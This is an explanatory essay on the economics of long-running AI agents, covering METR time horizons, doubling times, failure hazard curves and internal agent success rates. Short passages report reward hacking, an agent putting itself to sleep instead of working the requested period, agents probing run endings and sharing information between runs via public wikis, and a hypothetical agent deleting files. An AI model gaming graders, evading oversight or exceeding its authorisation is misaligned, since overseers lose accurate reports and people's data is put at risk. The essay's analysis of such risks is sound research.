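# Cheap long-running AI agents: the value of work that fails half the time and the cost of rare misbehaviour

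## Task length, run length and the two claims about cheap agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking many steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In 2026, agents can finish some tasks that would take a skilled person weeks, for a small fraction of that person's wage. They also fail often, and occasionally they take actions that nobody requested and that someone would have forbidden. Whether agents are worth running, and for whom, depends on how much work a run replaces, how often runs fail, how much it costs to run the agents and check their work, and how often and how badly they do harm.

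*MirrorCode* is a test of AI agents that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The agent has to rebuild a whole program without its source code or internet access, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks.

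The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They missed an edge case in a little-used command for date annotations, so they did not strictly complete the task, though Epoch AI calls them near-perfect. A more serious doubt is that gotree is open source, so the original code was probably in the model's training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of being memorised and failed to rebuild others that did. It concludes that memorisation does not explain most of the performance, but cannot rule out that it helps.

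### How the time horizon is measured

The 2 to 17 weeks are the task length, meaning the time a skilled human needs. Researchers usually compare agents by their 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method.

The researchers began by timing people. Their 170 tasks, mostly in software, took from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric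 mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives very slow ones less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times, so they estimated the lengths.

Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight runs for each pairing of agent and task, and automatic graders marked every run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the pass mark was roughly what the humans had achieved. For each agent Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to success against the logarithm of task length:

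$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the task length, and *h* and β are numbers chosen to fit that agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

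The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes it as *h* multiplied by (1/*p* − 1) to the power 1/β. For 80% success, (1/*p* − 1) is a quarter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five implies a β of about 0.86. An agent would then succeed on 88% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long. For 98% success, tasks would have to be about a ninetieth as long as the 50% horizon, or roughly ten minutes for an agent whose 50% horizon is 16 hours.

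The ten-minute figure is not very reliable, because two fitted numbers cannot describe the middle of the curve and both its ends. A January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, says that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. The same note puts it at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

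Some of that looseness comes from the human data. The method drops failed human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changes the estimated speed of progress. Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the relation between the two from the data, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

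Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set that METR (2026) introduced in January take eight hours or more, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time-horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

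METR says that agents fall between two extremes, either of which would give a 50% horizon of two hours. At one extreme, an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, and at the other, it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure therefore helps with the tasks that have mixed results, but wastes the buyer's money on those that always fail.

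### Hours of human work and hours of running

METR explains in its list of common questions that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take a 16-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The gotree run took 14 hours to do work that would take an engineer 80 to 680 hours, assuming a 40-hour working week.

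Agents now run for days, but running time is separate from task length. An agent worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. Running time depends on how fast the model generates text, on the budget and on when the agent stops, and none of these measures how hard the task was. A person can also lengthen it by asking the agent to work longer. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents tasks with an added instruction to work for a set period, from about a minute up to 60 hours. When the requested time for the same task grew sixteenfold, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran about twelve times as long and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 about twice as long. Scores improved on only about a quarter of the tasks.

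Many small jobs also do not add up to a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or runs could each do one. In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on earlier steps, as in debugging a complex system where every repair exposes a new fault.

A horizon also measures how long a task would take a competent person who is new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, an agent that completed a 16-hour task would save a firm only one to three hours of its own maintainer's time. These horizons are for software and research tasks. According to the January note, horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical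 program, are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Buying work that fails half the time

The economic claim for cheap agents is that a run costing hundreds of dollars is worth buying at a 50% chance of success if success replaces thousands of dollars of labour. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, rebuilding gotree by hand would cost from $8,000 to $68,000 across Epoch AI's range. If half of all agent runs failed, independently of one another, a buyer would need two on average and would spend about $500. If nine in ten failed, the buyer would spend about $2,500 on average, still well below the lowest estimate for the engineer. On this argument, even an unreliable agent is worth using if it is cheap and its failures are easy to recognise.

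In mid-2026, the best agents succeeded at such work about half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 led the other models on MirrorCode in June with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Kwa and colleagues had already written that they could not rule out that a system able to do one-month tasks, "even at 50% reliability", would transform society.

MirrorCode suits the claim unusually well because a set of tests can immediately show whether the rebuilt program works. Much paid work has no such test. The January note says that some tasks, where errors are costly and hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It adds that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and a person will need longer to fix each failure.

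### Failure and misbehaviour

A failure is a run that does not deliver the result asked for. Misbehaviour is an action that the user or developer did not authorise and would object to, whether or not the task succeeds. An agent that gives up on a program after 14 hours has failed without misbehaving. If it delivers the program but deletes a colleague's files along the way, it has misbehaved, but the run still counts as a success when the success rate is calculated.

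AgentTime contains a mild real case of misbehaviour. Astra was told to work for the full period, but in 14 of 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. The result may still have been good, and the harm was close to nothing. The researchers do not treat the sleeping as evidence of evading oversight. They also cite a public investigation of a stranger case, in which agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end and shared information between runs on public wikis.

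Misbehaviour can also hide a failure. In a reward hack, the agent gets a passing grade by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. METR searches its runs for reward hacks using language models, keywords and human readers, and reviewers then correct the scores. A customer who checks only whether the tests passed would count a reward hack as a success.

### Rare harm and heavy use

The opposing claim is that when agents are used on an enormous scale, even a tiny rate of harmful acts can outweigh all the harm from ordinary failures, because each one can do more damage. When a buyer notices a failure, they lose the price of the run, the effort of checking it and some time. But an agent with access to live systems can destroy data or leak secrets, which can also harm people other than the buyer.

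Suppose agents make 100 million runs a year, failures waste an average of $20 per run, and one run in 100,000 does serious harm. Failures then cost $2 billion a year, and there are 1,000 harmful events. If the average harmful event costs more than $2 million, these events cost more in total than the failures.

The $2 million threshold doesn't depend on the number of runs, because that number multiplies both sides of the comparison. But with heavy use, a harmful event that testing would probably miss happens about three times a day. METR evaluates a model with roughly 1,000 runs, which is plenty for estimating a success rate near one half. If one run in 100,000 is harmful, the chance of seeing any harmful runs among those 1,000 is about 1%.

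Long runs can change the comparison, because an agent that takes more actions has more chances to take a bad one. A 19-day run lasts more than thirty times as long as a 14-hour one. How quickly the risk grows with running time has to be measured, and it cannot be read from horizon curves, which compare different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that such a comparison cannot separate how risk changes during a task from differences between tasks.

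### One account for both claims

Both claims are about terms in the same sum:

**net value = runs × (labour saved − run cost − checking cost − losses from missed failures − misbehaviour rate × average harm)**

Each term inside the brackets is an average over all runs. Labour saved is the value of the human work that a success replaces, multiplied by the success rate. A failed run saves no labour but still incurs the run and checking costs, and if nobody catches the failure, it also adds the losses from relying on a bad result. The last term applies to both successful and failed runs. The sum covers everyone affected, so the net value is larger for a buyer who does not pay for harm to others than it is for society.

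The table shows the calculation for two kinds of run. All the figures except the $251 are assumptions, including the 50% success rate in both columns.

| Average per run | Two-week software project | Half-hour office errand |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $4,000 | $25 |
| Run cost | $251 | $1 |
| Checking cost | $500 | $5 |
| Losses from missed failures | $250 | $4 |
| Left over before misbehaviour | $2,999 | $15 |
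| Average harm that cancels it, at one event in 100,000 runs | about $300 million | $1.5 million |

If the software project and the errand have the same rate of misbehaviour per run, it takes two hundred times as much harm per event to cancel the project's value, and the danger lies mainly in cheap everyday use. But the project runs for 14 hours and the errand for perhaps five minutes. If misbehaviour grows in proportion to running time, the project's rate is 168 times the errand's, and the average harm that cancels the project's value falls to about $1.8 million, almost the same as for the errand.

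## How fast the length of tasks agents can do is doubling

The two-week software project in the table is worth buying only if agents can finish such projects about half the time. At the end of 2025, the best agent METR had tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had that success rate on tasks of about five hours. How soon agents can handle two-week projects depends on the doubling time, the period in which the time horizon of the best models doubles. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to 4.3 months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026.

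### METR's three estimates

The seven-month figure comes from the paper by Kwa, West and colleagues that introduced time horizons, and it covers models released from 2019 to early 2025. When METR added models from later in 2025, the doubling time on the same 170 tasks was 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223). Fourteen of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only six of the 14.

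In January 2026 METR moved to the larger set of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, agents could easily cheat or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had human times for only five of them, one fewer than before, and used estimates for the rest. On this set, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days (4.3 months), with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

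About half of the drop from 196 days to 131 comes from counting only models released since 2023. Growth had been slower before then, so these models had a doubling time of 165 days even on the old tasks. The rest comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also ran only 14 models on them, compared with 33 on the old set. Counting from 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time further, to 89 days, but that estimate is based on even fewer models.

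By spring these tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best agents. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that METR, where she works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent can do most of the hardest tasks available, it is hard to tell from its results where it would start to fail. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which makes growth look slightly slower. The last model added to this version of the chart was Claude Mythos Preview, in May.

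The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and second-hand, but 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within January's interval of 107 to 161 days. The November result is therefore better read as support for the January rate than as evidence of a new acceleration.

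The two horizons give a rough check on the doubling time. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and METR published its update a year later. If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour work week, the best models' horizon rose from five hours to 40, doubling three times in at most 12 months. That is an average of at most four months per doubling. This assumes that horizons measured on the old and new tasks are comparable.

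### What the doubling times add up to

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* each year. The table starts from a five-hour horizon in late November 2025. Reaching 40 hours takes three doublings, and reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about 8.6.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 5 to 40 hours | Date of a 40-hour horizon | Time from 5 to 2,000 hours |
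|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 21 months | August 2027 | 5.0 years |
| 4.3 months | 7 times | 13 months | December 2026 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 11 months | October 2026 | 2.6 years |

Whether the doubling time is 4.3 or 3.6 months makes little difference to when agents reach a 40-hour horizon, but the old seven-month rate would put that date most of a year later. Small errors in the doubling time matter more over longer periods. January's interval of 107 to 161 days allows growth of about 5- to 11-fold a year, and would put a 2,000-hour horizon between two and a half and nearly four years after the start.

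The improvement is less dramatic for a buyer whose tasks stay the same length. With the slope implied by the original paper (a β of about 0.86), an agent that succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks would succeed on 64% of them after one doubling, 77% after two and 86% after three. At the November rate, three doublings would take about 11 months and cut failures from 50% to 14%. That is a large saving where failures are expensive, but the agent would still fall short for a buyer who needs 98% success.

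Forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours for tasks like METR's. The work-week horizon for November, about 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess.

Cotra also doubts that the horizon will mean much once it reaches several weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month of software work is easier to split, and she suspects that many projects lasting several months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. She thinks this probably won't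 fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

### Tests of the trend

METR measures agents' time horizons by how long tasks take people, so errors in the human times carry over into the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty about each task's human time widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. The effect would be larger if the recorded times were all too short or all too long by as much as individual people differ from one another. Every horizon would then move by a factor of 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could really be about two hours or eleven and a half.

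The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the ratios between models unchanged. Such an error does shift the date when agents reach a given task length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move that date about four months earlier or later at the November rate, and about eight months at the old rate.

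METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this. If METR did this, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and real growth would be faster than METR measured.

Doublings don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get little harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of length. The trend since 2023 begins with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and reaches 320 minutes with METR's January figure for Opus 4.5, which is six and a half doublings. About three of those were below 30 minutes, so some of the early growth required little improvement in ability.

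Growth since then has been entirely on tasks where length and difficulty do rise together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, or every 4.3 months if METR's later correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged. Two models with wide confidence intervals are weak evidence of a trend, but they show no sign that growth slowed when the doublings became harder.

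Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model that is not expressed in hours, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of hours of human work.

Their analysis also shows why more runs of the same tasks would not make the estimates much more precise. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% are. Because the second and third attempts at a task mostly repeat the first result, narrower intervals require more tasks, and METR has the fewest tasks of the kind needed, long ones with reliable human completion times.

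No theory explains why the horizon should grow exponentially. METR fits an exponential because, for models up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date. On its time horizons page, last listed as updated in May 2026, METR says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing.

### Work that a program cannot grade

All of these estimates rely mainly on tasks whose success can be tested automatically, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and developers strengthen whatever led to success, so they need a quick and reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Code and mathematics usually provide one, but choosing a research direction does not, because people may disagree about the result or have to wait months for it.

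The November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

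METR had seen signs of this before. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her own organisation, Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

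Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty when a task has a clear result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. Agents used more steps on longer tasks, but their success also depended on how much they had to see and react to on the screen. The researchers conclude that trends from software tasks apply only partly to this kind of work.

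For a buyer, this means that the length of tasks agents can do is growing fastest in work that is also cheap to check. Someone who needs a week-long task done that depends on judgment may get less reliable work and have to pay an expert to assess it.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies now publish some figures on their own use of agents. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 18 November it published a second report with the same main title, on where agents' performance remains uneven.

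The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without anyone stepping in 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents that can do some tasks of several days still fail on most tasks of a single working day.

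Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of the checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If the two kinds of task were about equally long, a gap this large on METR's curve would correspond to a seventeenfold difference in horizon, which is four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the November rate. A buyer can therefore learn little about a particular job from an average across all delegated work.

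OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. Placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's type of curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's pace, but both estimates are far shorter than the work week that METR reportedly found for GPT-6 Astra.

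The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and put the 80% horizon much further below the 50% horizon. These 80% estimates are extrapolated well beyond the range of the data. If they are right, the ability of agents at OpenAI to do longer work improved much faster than their reliability on short work. METR, by contrast, finds very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons.

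### Naam's critique and the replies

The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the best-known forecasts. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the METR horizons of newer models using extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These estimated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work for the same models, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of extremely fast AI progress, are 111 and 114 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's, respectively.

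Naam also compares the best model available anywhere on 1 September with the two companies' internal results. On the index, that model has an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal 80% horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above, and about 9 minutes at Google. But the ratios of 33 and 41 are a fairer comparison, because they compare each company's results with its own model.

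Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to judge them, while real work is messy. Naam also says the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than either the extrapolations or *AI 2027* implied. The rough curves fit that claim, since the 80% horizon on them is nearly flat. But the 50% horizon on the same curves more than doubles, so Naam's evidence counts against forecasts of reliable work much more than against the growth that METR reports at 50%.

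Much of the gap in level may come from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code such people took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. If OpenAI counts the hours of researchers who already know the code, a difference of that size would shrink Naam's factor of 33 to between about two and seven. That would support METR's measurements, but for a firm whose staff know their code equally well, the internal figures are the better guide to how much labour an agent replaces.

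Naam's essay also considers three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting a general score to hours does add error, especially beyond the task lengths that METR could measure. Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask for something that the data or tools do not allow, whereas METR tries to remove faulty tasks. Impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. If one task in ten were impossible, the measured 80% horizon would be less than half its true length, and if more than one in five were, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

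The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has published less. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task under human supervision, so the figure is not a success rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks help from AI probably explains most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Naam calls irresponsible. None of these sources gives a horizon for Anthropic's internal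 work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The rise in OpenAI's success rate from 23% to 46% between March and October could overstate or understate how much the agents improved, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and the mix changed. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well, which would have raised the success rate even with the same models. They may also have handed over harder jobs of the same length as the agents got better, which would have lowered it. OpenAI could separate these two effects by giving October's agents the tasks that its researchers delegated in March.

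## How the chance of failure builds up over a long task

At OpenAI, the agents' 50% horizon seems to have grown much faster than their 80% horizon. The gap between the two depends on how the risk of failure builds up over a task. Statisticians describe this with the hazard rate, the chance that a run fails in the next unit of work if it has not failed already.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest possibility is that the hazard rate never changes. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fits METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve does. Each agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does, and the half-life is the agent's 50% horizon *h*. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

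$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a half-life of 40 hours of human work has an even chance of getting through the first 40 hours of a task. If it does, it has an even chance of getting through the next 40, so it completes an 80-hour task one time in four.

Setting *S*(*t*) equal to a success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives a horizon of *h* × log₂(1/*p*). For 80% success the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. This matches the fact that three stretches of work with an 80% chance each have a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of all succeeding. For 99% success the logarithm is 0.0145, so the horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth of the 50% horizon.

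Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them ruins the whole. If agents rarely recover from a mistake, the number of chances to fail grows in proportion to the work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%.

Ord did not formally test how well a constant hazard fits the data, and two observations fit it poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of a quarter instead of the third that a constant hazard implies, though noise could account for the difference. The human results fit much worse. About half of people succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard only 0.4% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that averaging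 over people of different ability would produce the same pattern, even if each person had a constant hazard.

### How far the 99% horizon falls below the 50% horizon

On METR's logistic curve, the ratios between horizons depend on the slope β. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/β), and the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 99^(−1/β). If β is 1, these factors are 1/4 and 1/99. With the earlier β of 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 1/210 of the 50% horizon, a third of what the half-life model gives.

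Recent models differ a good deal in how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 90 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon, at 12 hours, but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the order at 80% could easily be reversed. Still, a buyer who needs an 80% success rate has no good reason to choose between these two models by their 50% horizons.

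Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, which puts its 99% horizon at 20 seconds. The half-life model, starting from the same 50% horizon of 12 hours, puts it at ten minutes.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains why the logistic figure is so low. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Fitting those few failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's runs on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The 99% horizon on this steeper curve would be around four minutes, twelve times the earlier figure.

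Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR cannot rule out an increase of anywhere from zero to 50%.

### Does the hazard fall as a task proceeds?

In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

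$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *s* sets the scale and *k* determines how the hazard changes over time. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's half-life model. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, as the risk of dying does for newborn animals.

Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this means that a run becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their *k* was no lower.

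In February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He fitted a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, and found that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls during a task. The curve's better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. He pointed out that if two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower *k* does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones.

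The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours (one work week), the horizon METR reportedly found for GPT-6 Astra.

| | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 0.86 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 36% | 35% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 12% | 6% |

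The existing data give little reason to prefer either of the last two columns. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others. At very high success rates, his Weibull horizons were 10 to 100 times shorter than his logistic ones, and Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20 for a 99% success rate. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks to determine which curve fits better.

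### Why one curve cannot show what happens during a task

Hamilton and Ord inferred from success rates on separate tasks of different lengths that the hazard falls during a task. None of these studies observed the fall directly, and Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that such data cannot support the inference.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks (the hard ones) and 16 hours on the other half (the easy ones). It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, so its chance of failing in the first hour seems to be 27%. It succeeds on 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks, which looks like a chance of failing of only about 4% per hour between those lengths. The hazard appears to have dropped sharply, although it is constant on every task. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks,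 so its successes at those lengths come almost entirely from the easy ones.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that if β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly. So can a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise, and if β is below 1, so can one whose hazards fall slightly. β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six recent models on Metavert's list. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a *k* of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord took as evidence of a falling hazard.

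The 80% horizon is also complicated by differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) models METR's data with these differences included. In that model, the 80% horizon differs about tenfold depending on whether it describes a typical task or the average over all tasks of that length. A buyer with one kind of job could therefore need a very different figure, from the same data, than a buyer with varied jobs.

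### What repeated runs add

Zhao uses METR's repeated runs of each task to separate the two explanations, by comparing the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed.

If the hazard is constant, two runs of a ten-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard 20-hour task. The chance that both ten-hour runs succeed therefore equals the chance that the 20-hour run succeeds, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard rises during a task, the second ten hours are riskier than the first, so the single task that matches the risk of the two runs is shorter than 20 hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than 20 hours. In general, the matching task is 2^(1/*k*) times as long as the original, so a factor below two indicates a rising hazard and a factor above two a falling one.

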